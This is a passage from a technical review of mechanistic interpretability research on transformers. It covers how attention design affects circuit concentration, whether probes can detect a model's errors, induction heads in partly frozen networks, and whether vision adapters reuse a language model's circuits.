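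Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with three Pythia models, which use standard attention. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. In the induction task, the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. One set of facts contains those that every tested model in the family knows, and the other contains those that the particular model knows.

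| Model | Indirect object identification | Induction | Facts known to whole family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Every Qwen model needs fewer removals than every Pythia model on all three tasks. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. But the gap varies widely. It is small for indirect object identification, and when each model is tested only on facts it gets right, Pythia-6.9B needs only 4 removals. Pythia-160M cannot do the induction task, so its figure for that task is not evidence about a circuit.

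Besides their training data, the two families differ in tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the factual test, Pythia received sentences to complete, while Qwen received questions to answer. The facts "known to the whole family" number 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen, so the comparison of 50 removals with 1 uses different sets of facts.

A more basic problem is that one removal means different things in the two families. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a KV head disrupts seven query heads at once. In Venkatesh's list of the five most important heads for indirect object identification, all five share a single KV head in each Qwen model. For induction, Qwen2.5-1.5B needed six removals, and the first alone was not enough, so the six must have covered between two and six KV heads. Counted as query heads, that is 12 to 36, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Qwen's apparent advantage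 on induction may therefore come entirely from the unit of counting. On facts a difference remains, with 6 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B against 36 or 50 in Pythia-1.4B.

It is also doubtful that the single Qwen head is a circuit for factual recall. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B it sits in the first layer, and the same KV head also matters most for indirect object identification. All later layers build on what the first one writes, so removing this head might damage almost anything the model does. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random middle-layer head, which did not harm indirect object identification. A more informative control would have been to remove the first-layer head and test the model on ordinary text or unrelated tasks. If performance on these fell just as much, that would suggest the whole model depends on the head, and the experiment would tell us little about how the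 model recalls facts.

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" within the Qwen family, in which factual recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper's text gives eight head removals for the 0.5B model, but its results table gives one, the same as for the larger models. If the table is right, there is no transition in the number of heads. The location still changes, since removing the whole first attention layer makes the 0.5B model lose 36% of its accuracy on facts and the two larger models lose more than 90%.

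Grouped-query attention may well concentrate circuits, since it makes several heads share the same values. To test this, researchers would have to train matched models with and without it and compare the effects of removing the same amount from each.

### Can a probe read when the model is wrong?

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies an internal signal rather than a circuit. Language models sometimes give a high probability to a wrong token, and the output alone then gives a monitor no sign of the error. The model's internal states might still indicate it. Carmichael defines observability as how well a linear probe predicts a model's loss on each token beyond what activation size and output confidence (the probability of the model's top choice) reveal. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

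The controls are needed because a probe can score well just by reading confidence. A partial correlation removes that contribution. With confidence as the only control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

where r₁ is the correlation between the probe's score and the loss, r₂ the correlation between the score and confidence, and r₃ the correlation between the loss and confidence. Suppose the score correlates 0.5 with the loss, and both correlate −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. More than half of the probe's apparent success came from confidence.

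Carmichael applies the same idea to ranks and uses two measures:

ρ = correlation of probe score and loss, controlling for confidence and activation size

r_OC = the same, controlling also for the loss that a small network predicts from the model's final layer

The second measure, the output-controlled residual (r_OC), shows whether a middle layer contains information that this small network could not recover near the output. In GPT-2 small, the raw correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.29 with the first two controls, and r_OC is 0.14. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Any study that reports raw probe scores for this kind of target may overstate what the internal states add.

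### The Pythia results

Comparing Pythia models of different sizes suits this question better than comparing model families, because Pythia's developers trained all sizes on the same corpus with the same tokenizer and similar settings. Carmichael trained seven probes per model on Wikipedia text and reported the average at the best layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | ρ | r_OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
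| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **Pythia-410M** | **24** | **16** | **0.105** | **0.043** |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **Pythia-1.4B** | **24** | **16** | **0.106** | **0.003** |
| **Pythia-1.4B, deduplicated data** | **24** | **16** | **0.100** | **−0.012** |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
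| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael calls the low result "observability collapse". The 1B model lies between the two collapsed sizes and scores 0.246, so size cannot explain the collapse. A poor choice of layer cannot explain it either, because no layer of the collapsed models scores much higher. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to zero, so even the collapsed models retain a weak signal.

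A nonlinear probe recovered some of what the linear one missed. On test data it raised Pythia-1.4B's score from 0.129 to 0.172, still below the 0.21 that Carmichael requires for a healthy model. But that threshold is not consistent across model families, since Gemma 3 1B, which Carmichael counts as healthy, scored 0.174 with a linear probe on the same kind of test.

The probability of such a pattern by chance is 2 in 28, or about 7%. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight Pythia sizes. The 410M and 1.4B models, which had the two lowest scores, share a shape, but so do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Low scores for either pair would have looked equally meaningful, and there was no reason in advance to single out one of them. Carmichael gives the probability as 1 in 28, which counts only the first pair. The deduplicated model strengthens the case against chance, since it is a separate training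 run of the same design and gave nearly the same result.

Even if the pattern is real, it does not show which design feature is responsible. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of depth and head count cannot be separated. Deeper models and models with more heads are both healthy, so more of either is not always worse.

### A signal that forms and then fades

Carmichael also followed two models of equal width through training. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

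| Training step | 1B: ρ | 1B: perplexity | 1.4B: ρ | 1.4B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 32.3 | 0.156 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

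Both models start with a readable signal, but the 1.4B model ends with little of it, even though it becomes the better predictor. Its r_OC rises to 0.113 at step 1,000 and falls to 0.003 by the end of training. An architecture with 24 layers and 16 heads can therefore support the signal, but better prediction does not guarantee that the signal survives. Carmichael suggests that developers could intervene after the signal forms and before it is lost, and calls this "signal engineering", but has not tried it.

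The same figures weaken the claim that architecture decides the outcome. At step 16,000 both models would count as collapsed, and at step 64,000 both would count as healthy. The 1B model gains 0.12 between steps 16,000 and 32,000, and the 1.4B model loses 0.09 between steps 64,000 and 128,000. These changes within single training runs are about as large as the final gap of 0.10 between collapsed and healthy models. The final results might have looked different if training had stopped at another point. The paper's small error ranges do not rule this out, because they come from retraining the probe and not the language model.

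The early signal may also differ from the one that later disappears. At step 256 the models can barely predict text, and their errors may depend on something as simple as how rare a word is. Carmichael trained new probes at each checkpoint, and the layer where they worked best changed during training, so the probes may have picked up different information at different times.

### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

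Collapse also occurs outside Pythia, in models of other shapes.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | ρ | r_OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Qwen 2.5 scores between 0.21 and 0.28 at all six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters it scores 0.263, almost three times Llama's score. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width, the same number of layers and heads, and grouped-query attention, yet Mistral scores more than three times as high. Carmichael infers that the training recipe changes which designs collapse. The comparison suggests the stronger conclusion that a model's shape is not enough to predict its observability, so the paper's title overstates the role of architecture.

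The ranking of models also depends on how they are measured. When Carmichael trained and tested the probes on C4, a large collection of web text, Qwen 2.5 3B scored −0.02 and Llama 3.2 3B −0.03. The difference returned for probes trained on Wikipedia and tested on C4, where Qwen scored 0.19 and Llama 0.04. The choice of controls also affects the score. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ρ drops from 0.24 to 0.10 once the calculation also controls for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. So some of what the probe detects in a healthy model is also visible in the model's output.

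For a monitor, the practical difference between healthy and collapsed models is modest. Carmichael had the probe flag the 10% of tokens it scored as most suspicious, then counted the errors (tokens with above-median loss) that it caught and a confidence monitor missed. These made up 9.8% of all errors in Qwen 2.5 7B and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama's ρ is about a third of Qwen's. In GPT-2 small they made up 10.8%, compared with 8.1% if tokens had been flagged at random. On questions that models answer with confident, fluent falsehoods, the probe did little better than chance.

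### Does a readable signal mean a findable circuit?

Carmichael states that observability does not show what the model itself uses. A model might carry a readable warning about its errors that plays no part in its computation. It could also have a compact circuit for some task but no such warning.

Carmichael and Venkatesh both tested the same three Pythia models. Of these, Pythia-160M has the highest observability and needs the most removals, both for indirect object identification and for the shared facts, while Pythia-1.4B has the lowest observability and needs the fewest. Three models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but they are enough to show that neither measure can substitute for the other.

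No other team appears to have published a replication of the Pythia result, but some of the models needed for one already exist. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released the PolyPythias, 45 new training runs with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes. The largest size is 410M, one of the collapsed designs. If all nine new 410M models also score about 0.10, the original low score is unlikely to be a chance result of a single run. If some score above 0.2, the low score depends on the run rather than the design. The released checkpoints would also show whether swings like those in the 1B and 1.4B models are common. Separating the effects of depth and head count would require training new models on the same data, for instance one with 24 layers and a different number of heads.

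## Do circuits still form when parts of a network are frozen during training?

Freezing experiments are better controlled than comparisons between model families. Researchers take one architecture, fix some of its weights, usually at their random starting values, and train the rest. If a circuit depends on training a certain part of the network, it should not form when that part is frozen. Most of these experiments look for the induction head, because researchers know how it works and which tasks require it.

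### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Take the prompt "k 4 m 7 p 2 m", where each letter is paired with a number and the model has to supply the number for the final "m". The circuit has two steps:

1. In one layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies what is there. The vector at "7" now also records that "m" came just before.
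2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "m" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "m". It therefore attends to "7" and copies it to the output.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this takes two layers. Until the first head has done its copying, the vectors at "7" and at the final "m" have nothing in common to match. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) tested transformers on a similar task with artificial text. Transformers with two layers got at least 95% of the predictions right, and those with one layer got about 55%.

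### Freezing the attention or the MLPs

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard transformer with three partly frozen versions. Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP weights at their random starting values. Frozen-QK does the same with the weights that produce queries and keys. MixiT (Mixing Transformer) has no queries or keys, and each head combines the positions in fixed random proportions.

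The retrieval task is the letter-and-number task with up to 30 pairs. In the chained version, the model looks up an item, then looks up the result, and so on for up to 16 steps. The last two columns give perplexity, where lower is better, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Version | Retrieval | Chained retrieval | Wikipedia text | Educational web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 16.1 | 21.1 |
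| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% | – | – |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 41.7 | 59.1 |

Frozen-QK can still retrieve because its attention depends on the prompt. The score that decides how much a position with vector x attends to an earlier position with vector y is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

Freezing W_Q and W_K doesn't fix the vectors x and y that they multiply. Training can still adjust the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start) and the trainable weights in earlier layers so that they write information in directions that the random matrices happen to match. In MixiT, each position combines information from the others in fixed proportions, regardless of what they contain. The answer in the retrieval task can be in any of 30 places, so no fixed proportions can pick it out.

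Fixed proportions are enough when the relevant information is always in the same place. MixiT adds ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy in a task where the digits to be combined occupy the same positions in every prompt. It is also slightly more accurate than the standard model at classifying restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative (92.6% against 90.6%). Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task needs circuits that adapt to the prompt.

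Frozen-QK's perplexity is 12% higher than the standard model's on the web text and a third higher on Wikipedia text. The paper's claim that it is competitive at language modelling is fair for the web text, but less so for Wikipedia.

The evidence that Frozen-QK contains an induction head is also weaker than its accuracy suggests. It consists of attention patterns from a two-layer model, in which one head attends to the previous token and a head in the next layer attends to the answer. Dong and colleagues did not remove or patch these heads, and Xu's experiments showed that attention patterns are a poor guide to what a head does. Since MixiT fails at the task, Frozen-QK must be matching tokens by content somewhere, but it is unknown how many heads are involved.

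Dong and colleagues also proved that one layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on current and earlier tokens. The proof allows as many heads as the approximation needs, so the solution may not be compact. The proof also does not show that training would find the solution.

Freezing the MLPs instead reduces how much the model can memorize. When the models had to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, the standard model learned all of them, while Frozen-QK learned 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP only 19%. Frozen-MLP has half as many trainable weights as the standard model, but that does not explain the whole drop, because it also stored fewer bits per trainable weight (1.13 against 2.98).

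### Which parts have to learn, and when

Bietti and colleagues froze more of the network, keeping the embeddings and several of the matrices that carry copied information at random values in a simplified two-layer transformer. An induction head still formed, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so a random matrix still gives each token a distinct vector that the trained matrices can learn to recognize. *Growing Transformers* (2025) reports that full language models can also work with frozen embeddings.

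The output matrix of the second layer, which turns what the induction head has copied into a prediction, did have to learn early. When Bietti and colleagues froze it for the first 300 training steps, the matrices that direct attention learned nothing. While the output matrix turns every token into noise, attending to the right token does not improve the prediction, so the error signal cannot train the attention matrices. The output matrix can learn while attention is still spread evenly, because the right answer always appears somewhere in the prompt. Freezing one part of a network can therefore stop another from learning, even if the frozen part does not direct attention itself.

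Freezing parts that the circuit doesn't need seems to do no harm. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified network, which starts with all weights at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Three of these make up the induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed slightly sooner. They could choose these three only because they already knew the circuit, which developers of a new model would not know.

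Restricting training might make a circuit easier to find. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network with eight heads in the second layer, and several of them became induction heads. Removing any one of these lowered accuracy by at most about 1%, because the others compensated. They then retrained the network with only one second-layer head switched on. Whichever head they chose, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. In such a network the matching step has no backup, so removing the active head would reveal it.

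### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every layer at random values and trained only the embeddings and the final matrix that converts vectors into logits. For modular addition, this left less than 1% of the weights trainable. The table shows accuracy for two-layer models, where width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

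| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The layers never changed, so training formed these circuits by finding a way to encode the tokens that makes the random layers carry out the task. The circuits resemble those that ordinary training produces. In the retrieval model, one head links each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer attends from the final marker to the correct value, as in an induction head. The modular addition model places the numbers on circles and scores similarly to a "clock" on the measures from *The Clock and the Pizza*.

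A researcher could not tell what such a model does from its layers' weights alone, because the same random layers would work for addition or retrieval, depending on the embeddings. Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting weights without running the model on realistic inputs may be a fundamentally limited way to understand it.

In the first layer of the modular addition model, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in internal states across inputs, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for 3%. The activity is concentrated in a small subspace that involves many neurons, so examining neurons one at a time would make the computation look diffuse. These figures do not show which directions the model uses.

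A second experiment gives more direct evidence that random layers can only carry out computations that fit into few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate the outputs of other small transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model grew from 12 to 16 to 32.

Random transformers also did worse than fully trained ones on richer tasks. They memorized 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for fully trained transformers. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. Dong and colleagues found that adding random layers reduced accuracy on ten-digit addition, from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. They attribute this drop to the vectors of different tokens becoming more alike as they pass through random layers.

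### A frozen slice of a pretrained model

Pretrained layers may already contain useful circuits, and developers rely on this when they connect a frozen language model to images or speech. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested this on inputs unlike text. It took up to six middle layers from Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer Google language model, froze them, and trained an interface to convert the inputs into vectors and read out the result. The smallest interface was linear and had 113,000 weights.

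The table gives the error per bit on sequences of length 30, where guessing would give 0.5. The second column shows the results when six frozen random layers replace Gemma's layers. The third shows the results for a small transformer trained from scratch, with 6.4 million trainable weights, about as many as one of the larger versions of the interface.

| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random layers | Trained from scratch |
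|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.068 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.379 and 0.380 | – |
| Associative recall | 0.051 | – | 0.440 |
| Nested brackets | 0.027 | – | 0.001 |

Gemma's layers do better than the random ones on both tasks where the table allows a comparison, so pretraining seems to add something beyond the architecture. But the six random layers may fail partly because random networks get worse with depth, as they did in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Frozen Gemma clearly outperforms a small transformer trained from scratch on associative recall, but does worse on copying and brackets. The small transformer may have done worse on recall because it trained badly, as it was trained with only two learning rates and two seeds. Recall is a form of retrieval, and two-layer transformers learned retrieval perfectly in both Zhong and Andreas's experiments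 and Dong's, although Bektursun's task has a different format.

In a simulated cube-moving robot task, a single frozen layer from Gemma averaged 60% success, compared with about 1% for the same layer with random weights. Depth cannot explain this gap. However, only two of the pretrained layer's three training runs did well, and the third fell to zero. On another simulated task, random weights did nearly as well as pretrained ones (87% against 97%).

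Bektursun then looked for the heads responsible. Head 28 in layer 26 stood out because it attends strongly to earlier occurrences of the same word in English text, and it also mattered for copying bits. In one trained version of the cube task, removing head 28 cut success from 63% to 10%, while removing a comparison head from the same layer cut success to 47%. But three other heads in the layer mattered even more, so this drop alone doesn't locate the mechanism in head 28. Removing heads with output weights about as large as head 28's lowered success by an average of 46 percentage points, close to the 53-point drop from removing head 28 itself.

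The study identified four important heads on the bit tasks, but they do not form a circuit on their own, since performance fell to chance or close to it on every task when only those four were left in place. Patching single heads also failed to transfer the relevant information between runs. Bektursun concludes that the circuit is distributed across the six layers, with redundant paths. The tests covered only a few heads, chosen in advance, so they do not rule out a compact circuit made of other heads.

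The recall results also show that freezing the layers does not determine which heads the network relies on. Removing a single head raised the error by 0.097 in one trained version, but removing that head and the other three together raised it by only about 0.02 in another. Bektursun suggests that each newly trained interface can use different heads from the same frozen layers. If so, a circuit map made with one interface may not hold for the next, even though the weights in the mapped layers are unchanged.

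## Do vision and speech adapters reuse the language model's existing circuits?

Bektursun trained interfaces into a few frozen layers of a language model. Developers do much the same with a whole text model when they adapt it to take images or speech, hoping that what it learned from text will carry over. If it does, a circuit researchers have mapped in the text model may also explain how the model handles images and speech. Otherwise, researchers have to search for circuits again for each kind of input.

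### How an encoder joins a language model

An image encoder is a network that cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small trained network, the projector, converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then receives a single sequence, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write in this form:

input = [proj(v₁), …, proj(vₘ), e₁, …, eₙ]

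Here v₁ to vₘ are the encoder's vectors for m patches, and e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of n text tokens. The same layers process both kinds of vector, and attention heads at text positions can read from image positions. Speech adapters work the same way, with one vector for each short stretch of audio.

Developers train the system on pictures with captions, and the error signal comes from the caption tokens that it predicts badly. Models differ in what happens to the backbone:

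| Backbone | Examples |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Ultravox (speech) |
| Frozen apart from a low-rank adapter | SALMONN (speech) |
| Trained further after text pretraining | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-Audio |
| Trained on text and images from the start ("native") | Gemma 3, GPT-4o |

Llama 3.2 Vision works differently. It has extra cross-attention layers, through which text positions read the encoder's output directly.

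### Recalling a fact about something in a picture

Researchers have traced how text models recall facts. When a model is given "The Perito Moreno Glacier is located in", MLPs in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the residual stream at the tokens of the glacier's name. Later layers use these facts at the end of the prompt to produce "Argentina".

A photograph of the glacier doesn't include its name, so the model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall the fact. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) calls this a two-hop problem. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the model recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the early MLPs that could have supplied the fact have already run.

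To test this, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about things shown in pictures from Wikipedia. Each model first had to name the thing in the picture, and the researchers discarded the question if it failed. The model then answered from the picture, while its original text backbone answered the same question with the name written out. Each model had to answer 1,000 valid questions. Native models have no separate text backbone, so both of their figures presumably come from the same model.

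In the table below, the gap is text accuracy minus picture accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap when the researchers asked the models to reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Type | Text | Picture | Gap | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | 17 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 11 | 17 |
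| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 12 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 5 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 2 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | −4 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 3 | 0 |
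| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0 | −4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 | −5 |

Eleven of the 14 models do worse with pictures than with text. The four LLaVA models lose more than a third of their text accuracy, while Gemma 3 loses none. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since a two-point difference on 1,000 questions could easily arise by chance. Each model answered questions only about things it had recognised, so the questions differ from row to row.

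### Where the recall happens

Venhoff and colleagues then looked inside three LLaVA models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. They added random noise to the image vectors, or to the tokens of the name in the text version, and scored each attention and MLP sublayer:

attribution = |gradient × (clean output − corrupted output)|

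The gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction responds to a small change in the sublayer's output. The product therefore estimates how much restoring the clean output would reduce the damage. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every sublayer.

With text, every model used the early layers at the positions of the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. With pictures, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL used the same two sites, but the LLaVA models used only the later one. The scores come from questions the models answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can evidently recall some facts without the early site.

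The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well at every layer. The probes read only the question's token positions, so they show at which layer the object's identity reaches those positions, though the image positions may carry it earlier.

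Venhoff and colleagues tested the two-hop account most directly by trying to correct LLaVA models' wrong answers. For each model, they collected 100 questions that it got wrong and its text backbone got right. They then copied the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs at the name's positions into LLaVA's early layers. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions. Back-patching, which copies LLaVA's own image states from later layers into earlier ones, corrected 13%.

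The comparison with random positions makes the method look better than it is. A picture has no name tokens to patch, so the researchers chose the position where the patch was predicted to favour the text model's answer most, and that answer was always right on these questions. The copied outputs also probably already contain the recalled fact. The repair therefore shows that LLaVA's later layers can use such a fact, but not that its own early MLPs would have supplied it if the model had recognised the subject sooner.

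The model can also get around the problem by reasoning in writing, because once it has written the glacier's name, the name enters the early layers as ordinary tokens. This almost closes the gap for Pixtral-Large and halves it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. But LLaVA-MORE's gap stays at 18 points and LLaVA-1.5-7B's widens, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers. Fine-tuning may also have erased some of what the backbones knew. The benchmark cannot distinguish lost knowledge from late recognition, because it compares a fine-tuned model with the original backbone. Asking the fine-tuned LLaVA models the same questions with the names written out would distinguish the two.

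### The adapter design does not settle the outcome

Venhoff and colleagues state that LLaVA's developers fine-tuned the LLaVA models end to end, so the early site went unused even though training could have changed every layer of the backbone. The LLaVA results therefore don't show that attaching an encoder to a frozen language model prevents the model's circuits from processing images.

Qwen2.5-VL also joins an encoder to a pretrained language model through an adapter, but it uses both sites that matter for text when it processes images. Its multimodal training covered more than 4 trillion tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 was trained on about 1.3 million examples. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the recovery. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their encoders, backbones and data. A cleaner test would follow one adapter model through a long training run and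 check whether the early site becomes active as the gap closes.

### Separate circuits for the same task

Even when the same layers matter for text and pictures, the model may use different parts of those layers for each. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B five tasks, each in a text and a picture version. In the counting task, the model saw either a list of objects or a picture of them, followed by a question such as how many bananas there are. The other tasks were arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene.

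For each version, they found the smallest set of high-scoring attention heads and neurons that kept more than 80% of the model's performance. This circuit contained on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for pictures. They then measured the overlap between the two circuits on a scale where random circuits of the same size score 0% and identical ones score 100%. They also swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions.

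| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of swapping that part of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| List or picture | About 0% | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Last position, where the answer appears | 38% | Little change |

The successful swaps suggest that the model reads the question and produces the answer in much the same way for both versions, despite the low overlap between their circuits. Repeated searches on a single text task can also return different circuits, as the Pythia copying study found, so comparing two text circuits from separate searches would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures. The failed swap is stronger evidence of different mechanisms, because the components that process the list cannot do the same job for the picture.

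The two studies seem to conflict on Gemma 3 12B. In the two-hop study, Venhoff and colleagues found that the model uses the same early site for names and pictures, while Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared components at those positions. The likely reason is that the two-hop study scored whole sublayers, and one MLP can use some neurons for names and others for pictures. Gemma 3 may therefore reuse the text pathway only at the level of layers, so a map of the neurons that recall facts from text might not apply to pictures.

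Nikankin and colleagues also tried back-patching, which copies image states from later layers into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. They tried many pairs of layers and kept the best, which favours the method. On factual recall, the gains were only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

Training on images from the start does not guarantee shared circuits either. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found features that combine what something looks like with what it means only in the higher layers of a smaller Gemma 3 model, and the model's visual features formed separate groups. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model learns computations specific to image vectors during large-scale multimodal training. Such a model could answer questions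 about both pictures and text by using a separate mechanism for each.

### What frozen backbones do with pictures

A frozen language model cannot build new circuits, so the projector has to produce vectors that the existing ones can use. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, who later ran the two-hop study, examined this case in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (June 2025). They joined a frozen image encoder to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model through a single linear layer. Because the language model did not change, they could use sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained on its internal states. At each layer they checked how accurately the autoencoder could rebuild the image vectors, how many features these activated, and whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture. All three measures settled only around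 layer 18 of 26, and they concluded that image vectors do not match the language model's own features before that point.

Krojer and colleagues got a different result by changing the comparison. They trained projectors for nine pairings of a frozen encoder with a frozen language model, and also tested six existing vision-language models. For each image vector, they searched for the most similar text states from any layer, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture. Across all 15 models and the layers tested, 68% of image vectors passed, compared with 24% using the logit lens, which compares each state with the model's output vocabulary. Image vectors in the first layers were most similar to text from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16.

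These two findings are compatible because the June 2025 study compared image vectors with text features from the same layer. An image vector that enters the first layer already resembling text features from the tenth would look misaligned, even though it carries meaning. This mismatch may also explain the two-hop failure, because early MLPs learned to recall facts from the vectors that text typically produces in early layers. No one has tested that link directly.

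Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also argue that image vectors are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model and change little afterward. In Google's PaliGemma, they replaced the states at image positions in the last three layers with those from layers 2 to 4, and the output barely changed. But this would also happen if the model had already moved the information it needed from the image positions to the text positions, so the test does not distinguish the two explanations.

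### A projector for a 743-billion-parameter model

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a projector with 50 million weights to connect a frozen image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion weights. They did the same for Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion. They tested the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and BLINK, which covers visual perception. They also ran the models without the pictures, because some questions can be answered without seeing them.

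| Test | GLM-5.2, no picture | GLM-5.2, picture | Nemotron, no picture | Nemotron, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
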